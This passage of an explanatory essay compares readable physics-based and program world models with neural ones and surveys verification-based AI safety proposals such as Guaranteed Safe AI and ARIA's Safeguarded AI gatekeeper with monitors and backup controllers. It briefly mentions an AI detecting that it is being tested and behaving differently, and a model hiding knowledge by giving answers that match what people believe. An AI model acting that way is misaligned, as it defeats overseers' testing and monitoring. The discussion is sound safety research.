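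*Hybrids* keep some of the equations. In NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google published in 2024, ordinary code solves the equations for large-scale air movement, and a neural network replaces the parameterisations. The researchers trained the network through the solver, so it learned corrections that work over many steps. NeuralGCM was about as accurate as ECMWF's ensemble up to 15 days ahead, despite using a much coarser grid. It could also simulate decades of climate when given the sea temperatures, but it did not extrapolate to substantially warmer climates.

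This division keeps the best-understood part of the code readable and gives up readability in the part that was already the hardest to justify. No model built this way has yet produced a leading operational forecast. Wessel and colleagues had to leave NeuralGCM out of their main comparison because it doesn't output the temperature near the ground.

### Folding proteins with an energy function

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In the physical account, the chain settles where its free energy is lowest. A *force field* is a formula for the energy of any arrangement of atoms. A typical one has terms for stretching, bending and twisting chemical bonds, plus a sum over pairs of atoms:

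pair energy = A/r¹² − B/r⁶ + C × q₁q₂/r

Here r is the distance between two atoms, and q₁ and q₂ are their electric charges. The first term stops atoms from overlapping, the second draws them weakly together, and the third makes opposite charges attract. *Molecular dynamics* calculates the force on each atom from the slope of the energy, moves every atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating a millisecond of folding takes about 500 billion steps.

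The method can work for small proteins. In 2011, Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to fold 12 of them, none longer than 80 amino acids, into roughly the shapes found by experiment. Many proteins have several hundred amino acids and fold far more slowly. Programs such as Rosetta therefore took shortcuts, assembling fragments of known structures and scoring the results with an energy function that combined physics and statistics.

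### AlphaFold and the altered binding site

Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested methods for predicting protein structure on proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Its main score, from 0 to 100, is the average percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom). For the hardest proteins, the best methods scored around 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold came close to 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 at CASP14 in 2020. Across all the proteins, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and its typical error along the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method.

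AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known structures. For each new protein, it also looks up related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. Force fields don't include this evolutionary evidence.

The strongest entries at CASP14 mixed physics and learning, so the results don't cleanly compare the two. Like AlphaFold 2, its closest rivals used neural networks. They used them to predict distances between amino acids, then built the structure with an energy function. AlphaFold 2 used a conventional force field at the end to fix small violations of chemistry, but this step hardly affected its accuracy.

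A network can find the right shape without representing the forces that produce it, just as a transformer can predict an orbit without representing gravity. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested this in a 2025 study of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, which predict how proteins bind to other molecules. They used an enzyme with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They first replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, which has almost no side chain and so removes most of what holds the ATP in place, and then with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The models mostly kept putting the ATP where it had been, in some cases with atoms overlapping.

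This is good evidence that the models rely on remembered pairings of proteins and molecules. However, the expected answers came from chemical reasoning, not from experiments on the altered enzymes, some of which might not fold. The models may also do well on natural proteins, which resemble their training data. The weakness matters more to someone designing a new protein or predicting the effect of a mutation.

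Some evidence suggests that AlphaFold 2 did learn something like an energy function. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found in 2022 that it could distinguish good structures from bad ones without the related sequences. They suggested that it uses those sequences to find roughly the right shape, then refines that shape with a learned energy function. The two findings are compatible, since a function learned from natural proteins may fail on a pocket that no natural protein has.

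Proteins also move, and a single structure doesn't show how. BioEmu, a 2025 model from Microsoft, generates thousands of plausible shapes of a protein per hour on one graphics processor, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. It learned from known structures, laboratory measurements of stability and more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular dynamics, so it depends on a physics code for part of its training, as weather emulators do. It doesn't show the order in which the shapes occur, so finding out how a protein gets from one shape to another still requires a simulation.

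### How readable the physics codes were

A large weather code has roughly a million lines, and no single person understands all of it. Many of its constants come from tuning. Climate modellers, for example, routinely adjust cloud parameters until the heat entering the planet balances the heat leaving it. Molecular force fields contain hundreds of constants that chemists fitted to quantum calculations and laboratory measurements. People can inspect both kinds of code, but they can understand only parts of them.

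Readable parts still help with repairs. Earlier versions of the IFS produced too much heavy rain that stayed in one place, so ECMWF (2026) revised the rules for convection and clouds in the May 2026 upgrade. The same upgrade disrupted the emulator. The team could not directly correct how the network represented snow on sea ice, so they tried two ways of retraining it and kept the one that scored better.

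Readable code does not guarantee an explanation, however. In April 2025, the physics ensemble underestimated a heatwave in France that the emulator predicted more accurately. Months later, according to Lang and Magnusson, ECMWF was still investigating why. The staff could use the equations to see where to look, but a forecast comes from billions of interacting calculations, and a reader would not notice the mistake in any one line of code.

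Forecasters had also long supplemented the physics with statistics. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard correction to the IFS ensemble, which replaces the ensemble's average temperature m with

corrected temperature = a + b × m + a seasonal adjustment

A similar formula corrects the spread. The method fits six constants to past forecasts for each box and lead time. The formula is easy to understand, but covering all the land boxes at ten lead times requires about 21 million constants, more than half the number of weights in GraphCast.

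### What readability costs

The same correction helps show how much accuracy is given up for readability. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS for temperature was 25 per cent lower than the raw physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 17 per cent lower. The correction alone lowered the physics ensemble's CRPS by 14 per cent. This leaves WeatherNext 2 about 13 per cent ahead of the corrected physics forecast and GenCast between 3 and 4 per cent ahead. The figures cover one variable in 2022, and both kinds of model have since improved, but they suggest that the loss of accuracy is moderate for everyday temperature. The neural networks' lead on record heat was larger, since the correction closed less of the gap there.

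Using only readable methods sacrifices much more in predicting protein structure than in forecasting weather. Simulating the folding of an ordinary protein from physics alone is still impractical, so a readable method would usually give no answer, or a much worse one than a neural network.

These scores don't measure how well a model predicts the effects of actions, which matters a great deal for a world model. Weather emulators learn from records in which no one intervened, and the contests score predictions of what happens without intervention. The test with the altered binding site is closer to an action, and the learned models did badly on it. With a physics code, a user can move a mountain range or swap an amino acid, and the equations still apply. The answer may be wrong, but a person can trace how the change affected it.

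Both fields also had unusually good data. ERA5 combines decades of worldwide measurements into a complete grid, and experimenters spent about fifty years filling the public archive of protein structures. Weather forecasts can be checked against new observations every day, and CASP provided blind tests of protein structure prediction every two years. The underlying physical laws also stayed fixed. Few other fields have all these advantages, and many, such as economics, have no trusted simulation code to fill gaps in the data.

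Where records are scarce, readable models may predict better than neural networks, as they did in the small simulated worlds where programs learned from a few episodes. This is only a possibility for messy real domains, because a lack of data also makes it harder to find the right equations. Some safety proposals need a readable model to compete with opaque ones, but in other domains the readable model may lose more accuracy than it did for temperature.

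## Studies of whether people can read and check large models

Giving up accuracy for a readable model makes sense only if people can do something with it that they couldn't do with a neural network. Researchers often take this for granted. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers simply declare their models interpretable, and separated three things that this can mean:

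- *Simulatability* means that a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability* means that each input, constant and calculation has a plain meaning of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency* means that people understand the learning procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single answer.

The program for the room with the sticking door has the first two properties. The 4,000-line model of Montezuma's Revenge has at most the second. No program that a language model wrote has the third, because nobody can predict what a language model will write.

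Simulatability also has two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for each prediction. A balanced tree of yes-or-no questions with a million endings is too large for a reader to take in whole, but they can follow any single prediction through it in about 20 questions. Lipton concluded that no format is inherently readable, and that a very long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

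Decomposability can mislead too. In a formula that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, so a reader who looks at that weight alone may wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu, or that it lowers it.

### Programs that nobody asked people to read

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and researchers have been writing policies as programs since before language models could write world models. The team behind *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) called its car-racing programs human-readable by construction, and thought that experiments could not easily demonstrate interpretability. Eight years later, *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) makes much the same case for programs that schedule jobs, and leaves studies with human readers to future work.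 One of its programs decides whether to give priority to the job with the most work remaining by checking whether

1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0

AO measures how many operations are available, and ST measures how much their durations vary. Anyone can do the five multiplications, and the signs show that varied durations count against the rule. But a factory manager might not notice if a sign were wrong.

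Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured the readability of policies without human readers, because studies with people are expensive. No type of program gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. The measure is useful for comparing programs, but researchers still have to show that it predicts what readers can do.

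*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested whether people could read a formula by giving them multiple-choice questions about its output and about how it behaves as one variable changes.

### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments on how people use short lists of rules. The rules were for choosing meals or medicines for aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. For example, a rule might be that an alien who is grumpy when it rains should get dairy or vegetables. Of 900 people recruited online, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. They had to work out a recommendation, check whether a given one followed the rules, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would change the result of that check.

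The table shows how much time each kind of complexity added to a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, meals | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining the concepts separately by name | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

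The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. Surprisingly, these readers were faster when a recurring idea was written out in full wherever it occurred (fourth row), although programmers learn to name such an idea and define it once.

This result is a reason for caution about library learning, which shortens programs by inventing named routines. But it may not apply to people who work with the same program every day. Each question in the experiment concerned a new alien, so readers had to learn a concept that they never used again. The rule lists were also short, with at most ten lines apart from definitions.

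None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. But people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a change than to work out a recommendation, and their odds of a right answer were between a third and four fifths lower. People who check a world model need to ask this harder type of question, since they want to know what would happen if the agent acted differently.

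### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on whether transparency helps people catch errors. The researchers asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula, a weighted sum of each apartment's features. The formula used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the formula.

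People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what it would predict. The test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature formula as a black box, although most would have done better to copy the predictions than to adjust them.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for this unusual combination, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in a repeat with 750 new people.

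Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later experiment they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. People who could see the weights also did better in an experiment where they had to estimate every price before they were introduced to the formula.

The mistake was an omission, like the missing rule in the chess-like game. The screen showed every weight, but the formula had no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and checking the arithmetic of the other terms can't reveal a missing one. A reader of a world model would probably do better to write down what should happen before looking at the program's prediction.

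Engineers debugging their own code may do better than these participants, who were members of the public and spent little time on each apartment. Simpler models don't necessarily help, though. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), the number of features had no detectable effect on people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate.

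### What a label refers to

The people in these experiments knew what every variable meant. John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that most of the apparent readability of such models comes from their labels. His example is a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, the model would make the same predictions, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

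Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. On this definition, checking whether a node labelled "tree" corresponds to trees is the same problem as checking whether a neuron does, and the label may only make people think they have already solved it.

Labels prove nothing, as the post argues, but its title goes too far. A reviewer of the post pointed out that size matters. A method that needs 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable in any useful sense. Structure also narrows down what a variable can mean. The sprinkler diagram fits many situations because it has only five nodes and some arrows. Far fewer things behave like `locked` in the door program. Turning a key makes `locked` false, and while it is true, pushing the door doesn't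 work. Some wrong meanings will still fit, as the experiments on perception showed.

Another reply is that people already use very large symbolic models. The Unity game engine simulates moving objects, Pixar's RenderMan calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates epidemics spreading around the world. No single person needs to understand the whole system. Someone who wants to change how a simulated disease spreads between cities can find the relevant part, edit it and rerun the simulation.

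This shows that a team can work with a model that no member could simulate by hand. But people designed these systems, so each part had an author who knew what it was supposed to represent, and the team could ask that person or read the documentation. When a search or a language model produces a program, somebody has to work out afterwards what the variables refer to, which is the problem Wentworth describes. Programs that people write can have this problem too, when a variable stops matching the thing it is named after.

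### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take 197 days. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

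The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had confirmed that the statement in Mathlib is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two programs confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
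4. Several independently written checkers went through the steps of the proof.

One of these checkers needed less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Only the first check required anyone to understand any mathematics, and the statement is very short. It says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½

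where ζ is a function closely connected to the primes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about 20 lines that a person has to read, including the statements of some more general results.

Even these lines need care, because the first formal version left out the condition s ≠ 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, about −0.977. If that arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Two other mathematicians noticed the problem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published their formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

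Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed the same kinds of checks. A second edition, meant to be readable, is longer, at 300,000 lines.

Having a certificate does not mean that anyone understands the proof. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on 13 unproved assumptions. Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. He is right, but Lean is an unusually good authority because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

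Proof checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a spate of bugs that people found with the help of AI models in Lean's core and other checkers during 2026. Breitner responded with a checker that has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used this checker on the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why a world model has no such certificate

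The method works because people can read the short statement that specifies what the long proof must show. This advantage shrinks as the statement gets longer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has also proved in Lean. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

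For a world model, the statement would have to be something like this:

for every state and action, `step(state, action)` is what happens next in the world

Proving in Lean that a world model's code correctly predicts what happens next would require a second world model written in Lean, because real events are not mathematical objects. Somebody would then have to check that second model. Replay verification tests the code's predictions against recorded cases, but no number of cases can prove that the predictions are always correct.

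A checker can still prove useful facts about the program. For the door program, one such fact is

for every state in which `locked` is true, `step(state, "push_door")` leaves the state unchanged

The proof covers every possible state, which testing could not do in a large program. But the theorem holds only for the model, so a real door with a broken latch could still open. A checker could also prove that a shorter or tidier program always gives the same output as the original, so that people could safely read the simpler version instead.

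In an invented world with complete written rules, such as a board game, the rules specify what a program should do, so one could in principle prove that the program follows them. For real doors or weather, people can write down some requirements, such as conservation of energy, and prove that the program meets them. Such a proof doesn't show whether those requirements are enough, which depends on how the world behaves.

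### AI assistants as readers

If people can't read a large program, they can ask an AI model to read it for them, which is already normal in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

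AI reviewers can find problems that people would miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One AI reviewer opened a paper's raw code and found what looked like a fatal error. The scientist assessing that review said a human reviewer would not have looked there. Some of the scientists used another AI system to check whether such findings were right.

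*More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied how AI reviewers handle faulty code. It disclosed that an AI model, which was also one of those under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. For one of the research questions, AI models also classified the reviews and settled their own disagreements, and no person checked the results.

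How much trust this requires depends on what the assistant reports. If it says that the door program is wrong when someone pushes twice, a person can run that case and see. If it explains what a program does, software can at least check that the explanation mentions only variables in the program and gets the direction of each effect right, as *Scheduling That Speaks* proposes. If it reports that it found no errors, a person has no specific case to run to confirm that.

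The value of a report of no serious errors depends on what share of them the assistant catches. Suppose one program in ten has a serious error and the assistant never raises a false alarm. Such a report then lowers the chance of a serious error from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent if the assistant catches 90 per cent of them, but only to about 9 per cent if it catches 10 per cent.

People can estimate how often a reviewer catches errors by planting some, but the rate varies widely with the kind of error. In the experiments for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught every textbook bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. The experiments also included errors that only someone who knew the field would recognise. In one, the code scheduled aircraft maintenance only after a certain number of flying hours *and* a certain number of flights, when reaching either limit should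 have been enough. The code was consistent, and the reviewer could not learn the correct rule from it. Across four AI models, detection rates for errors of this kind ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

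## Attempts to base AI safety on readable world models

Several groups have proposed relying on proofs instead of human or AI reviewers. People would still have to read a world model and a definition of harm, but a proof checker would then confirm that an AI system is safe according to both.

### A guarantee relative to a model

The best-known version comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their design adds three components to an AI system:

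- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces evidence anyone can check, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee may cover every possible input, or it may put an upper limit on the probability of harm. If no proof is available, the design also allows an estimate of that limit, which converges as the verifier uses more computing power.

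The argument for this design starts with the limits of testing. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Once other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

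A proof is only as good as the model it refers to, however. Suppose an AI system manages a hospital's electricity. It could save money by disconnecting the hospital from the grid for an hour every night and using two generators, either of which is powerful enough alone. The specification allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per night of losing power. Each generator fails on 1 night in 100, and the world model treats these failures as independent:

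chance that both fail = 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

The verifier proves that the plan is ten times safer than it needs to be. But both generators draw fuel from the same tank, and water in the fuel stops both on 1 night in 200. Such nights account for half of each generator's failures.

| Assumption | Chance that both fail | Limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures (the model) | 1 in 10,000 | Met |
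| Shared fuel (the world) | About 1 in 200 | Exceeded |
| Any connection possible (a cautious model) | At most 1 in 100 | Not proved |

The hospital would lose power nearly twice a year, though the model predicts one power cut in 27 years. The proof contains no error, and the records for each generator, taken separately, match the model perfectly.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the danger. They also want it to handle *Knightian* uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities. The last row of the table is an example, because it allows for any connection between the failures. A third generator of the same kind would not help, because all three might fail together. The AI system would have to leave the hospital on the grid until engineers found out what could stop both generators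 and added it to the model.

Readability should help here, because someone who sees the multiplication can ask whether the failures are independent. But the formula has no term for a fuel tank, and the apartment-price experiments suggest that people can easily overlook what a formula leaves out.

### Code that carries its own proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to keep neural networks out of most powerful deployed systems. Networks would help discover knowledge, write programs and search for proofs. The deployed system would be *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for much simpler properties. Secure hardware would run only programs with a valid proof.

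AI tools would produce some of the code by taking apart trained networks and translating them. The decompiling experiments have worked for only some small transformers. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make translation and proof much easier, but wanted people to keep control of the specification.

They acknowledged that a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct is hard to formalise, and suggested starting with easier problems. Computer security came first on their list, because it is fairly simple to state that nobody may gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

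### ARIA's programme

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, committed £59 million to a programme built on the three-part design. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned to show that a "gatekeeper" could let AI run critical systems safely. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. AI models help human experts to write a mathematical model of the setting and a specification, for example that the AI must be very unlikely to injure anyone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.
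2. Teams of people audit the model, because every later guarantee takes it as the truth.
3. Engineers train an AI controller for the task, and other AI models search for a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A simple, trusted program checks the proof.
5. During operation, a monitor compares sensor readings with the model, and a more cautious backup controller takes over when verification fails.

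The monitor could have caught the hospital's mistake, but only after the hospital had lost power twice. Under the faulty model, two power cuts in one year have a probability below 1 in 1,000, so the second would be strong evidence against the model.

Dalrymple looked for applications where the science was already well understood and the difficulty came from the number of interacting parts. Electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials were candidates. Even complete success would therefore not have shown how to model things that scientists don't yet understand.

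The larger aim was political. Dalrymple thought that governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if the research took less than 15 years and gatekept AI delivered more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. In a simplified model of their choices, Dalrymple put their current perceptions at 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped the programme would shift them to 13 years and 6 per cent.

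ARIA planned to fund the machine-learning part with a single award of £18 million and opened a competition for it with a deadline of 1 October (ARIA, 2025). It then stopped the competition. Dalrymple explained in an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

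It also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, which were meant to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this plan had depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and events had shown that they would.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director. In version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had gone to tools for modelling and proof, and judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient instead, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

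ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI progress and the politics around it, not because a gatekeeper had failed or a proof had turned out to be impossible. The change therefore doesn't refute the original idea, but as part of it ARIA cancelled the work that would have tested the idea most directly. Some of the earlier projects continue, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

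Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, partly because it needs a much simpler world model. A program's immediate surroundings are a programming language and a processor, which people designed and documented. HACMS, an American military research programme, also set a precedent by using formally verified software, including the core of an operating system. The software held up when expert attackers tested it on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

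If the new projects succeed, they will show that AI can make such proofs practical for ordinary software. They will provide much less evidence about whether anyone can write a trustworthy model of a hospital, where the surroundings include fuel, weather and people. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. For scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

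As AI takes over the search for proofs and makes them easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions. People will have to understand and audit these, so their readability will matter more.

### A world model without an agent

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda*, the 2025 proposal to find a readable world model by compression, is more ambitious and has far less funding. Ruthenis estimated that $40,000 would pay for a year's work. Ruthenis thinks researchers probably won't solve the full alignment problem in time, but could instead build a world model with no agent attached and use its knowledge to find another solution, such as a method for enhancing human intelligence.

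Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models mostly failed, and Ruthenis accepts the usual explanation that symbolic programs are hard to improve through a long series of small changes. The agenda therefore requires only the final model to be symbolic. The process that finds it could work differently, perhaps more like a neural network.

Ruthenis divides the task into three problems. One is to learn an abstraction from many examples of its parts, such as learning the concept of a cell from arrangements of molecules. Ruthenis thinks the theory for this is well developed, largely because of work by Wentworth and Lorell.

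Another problem is recognising the same object when it appears in different data. A glider in the Game of Life moves across the grid, so it can't be identified with a fixed set of cells. Ruthenis understood this problem informally but had no satisfactory mathematical statement of it.

The remaining problem is to sort raw data into comparable examples. A system needs many examples of gliders to learn what a glider is, but it cannot find them without already knowing that. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for solving this problem.

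The agenda contains no experiments and some of its arguments are private, so outsiders have little to assess. Ruthenis wants to share detailed ideas for powerful compression algorithms only with trusted people, out of a reasonable concern that the ideas could also help someone build dangerous AI. One commenter, who works on program induction, thought the plan needed a revolution in that field and asked what Ruthenis knew that its researchers had missed. Ruthenis offered to reply by private message.

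Another worry is that an accurate model of the world must include people, who are agents that can plan and deceive. Ruthenis suggests leaving people out of the data where possible, since a model of biology might be enough for medical research. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a good world model can be built without an agent. He argues that one could study the wrinkles in shirts for ever, so something has to decide which facts matter more. Ruthenis answers that the human operators can do this by choosing the data.

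### What readability might cost

Ruthenis claimed that people can understand their own world models, but a critic said that this is false for most skills. People can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how, and they speak grammatically long before anyone teaches them the rules. Ruthenis replied that everything a person consciously knows, including all of science, is still available in a form they can reason about.

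The critic answered that science is readable because scientists have to explain each step to one another, but that much of a scientist's own thinking, such as a sense of which ideas are promising, is not readable. As a wild guess, the critic put the penalty for readability at about "4 GPTs", meaning that a GPT-10 whose world model people understood as well as their own would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6.

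GPT-4 needed roughly 100 times as much computing power as GPT-3. If every generation required the same increase, four generations would be a factor of 100 million. Nobody has measured anything like this, and version numbers are a poor unit of measurement. The guess is also much more pessimistic than the weather comparison, where the loss was moderate, although forecasters had spent decades writing the equations.

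Ruthenis expects the overhead to be fixed, however large the model becomes, because of the invariance theorem. But the theorem limits only the length of the translated program, not the effort of finding a translation that people can follow. A Python program that simply runs the neural network would meet that limit without making the network any easier to understand.

Another commenter objected that making a model readable takes skilled people, whose number grows slowly, whereas developers can improve an opaque model by buying more computers. AI could do the work, but perhaps only once it could also automate most other research. Ruthenis replied that only the final reading would need people. ARIA has made a similar bet, since it intends its tools for large numbers of AI agents working under a small human team.

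How much of a disadvantage is acceptable depends on the competition. Dalrymple set the threshold at 5 per cent on the assumption that governments and companies might agree to hold back unconstrained AI. Without such an agreement, a readable system has to be useful enough for people to choose it over stronger opaque systems.

### Five million lines with meaningless names

Byrnes's more basic objection is that a large learned model will be inscrutable in any notation. Byrnes grants that replacing an image classifier's 100 million weights with 5 million lines of Python, containing a million meaningless variable names, would make it slightly easier to understand, but not by enough to matter. Tidying up the code would help only a little, because people can recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object and no short program captures that much detail.

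Byrnes also doubts that a world model's format has much to do with the distinctions that matter most for safety. For example, the difference between an AI advising someone and manipulating them is equally hard to define for a graph, a program and a neural network.

One reply is that code is easier to simplify and prove things about than a neural network, even when it is too long to read. For example, a small neural network may learn to do clock arithmetic by combining waves, while the same task in Python is `(a + b) % 12`. Byrnes considers this example unrepresentative because clock arithmetic needs no learned facts about the world.

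Ruthenis replies that size matters less if the model is well organised. Nobody could hold Wikipedia in their head, but anyone can find the article they need and follow its links. This is true, but Wikipedia's readers rely on titles that people wrote. A program found by a compression algorithm would have no such titles, so its readers would have to work out what each part was about before they could look anything up.

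The objection is strongest against programs of that kind. Programs written by language models don't look like Byrnes's example, because their variables usually have sensible names. But those names can be wrong, and a program may leave out much of the information in the language model.

### What the program's author leaves out

Suppose a language model wrote the program for the vault with the diamond. The model may well have learned from its training text that a photograph can fool a camera. But if no recorded transition involved a photograph, the program could pass every check without including one. A person could then read and understand every line without learning about the danger.

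Asking the language model what it left out of the world model brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the language model may have learned to give answers that match what people already believe. People can read a world model written as code, but the problem remains for the language model that wrote it.

The omission need not involve deception. A useful program leaves out nearly everything about the world, which is partly why systems that write a new program for each question work well. Whether an omission is dangerous depends largely on what chooses the actions.

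In many of the ARC-AGI-3 experiments, the language model chose the actions and used the program as an aid. Its plans could draw on anything in its weights, so the program recorded at best part of what the plans were based on. Someone who read only the program could not rule out that an action depended on something the model never wrote down.

The situation is different if an ordinary search algorithm chooses the actions using only the program and its current state. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an earlier essay, recommends something similar for a world model extracted from a trained AI. Under its proposal, people could discard the rest of the AI, then either train a new decision-maker on the readable model or write a search algorithm by hand.

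With such a planner, no hidden knowledge can influence the choice of plan. If the program has no variable that distinguishes a diamond from a photograph, the planner can't deliberately swap one for the other. Reading the program would then be enough to find out what the planner expects and why it prefers one plan to another, provided that:

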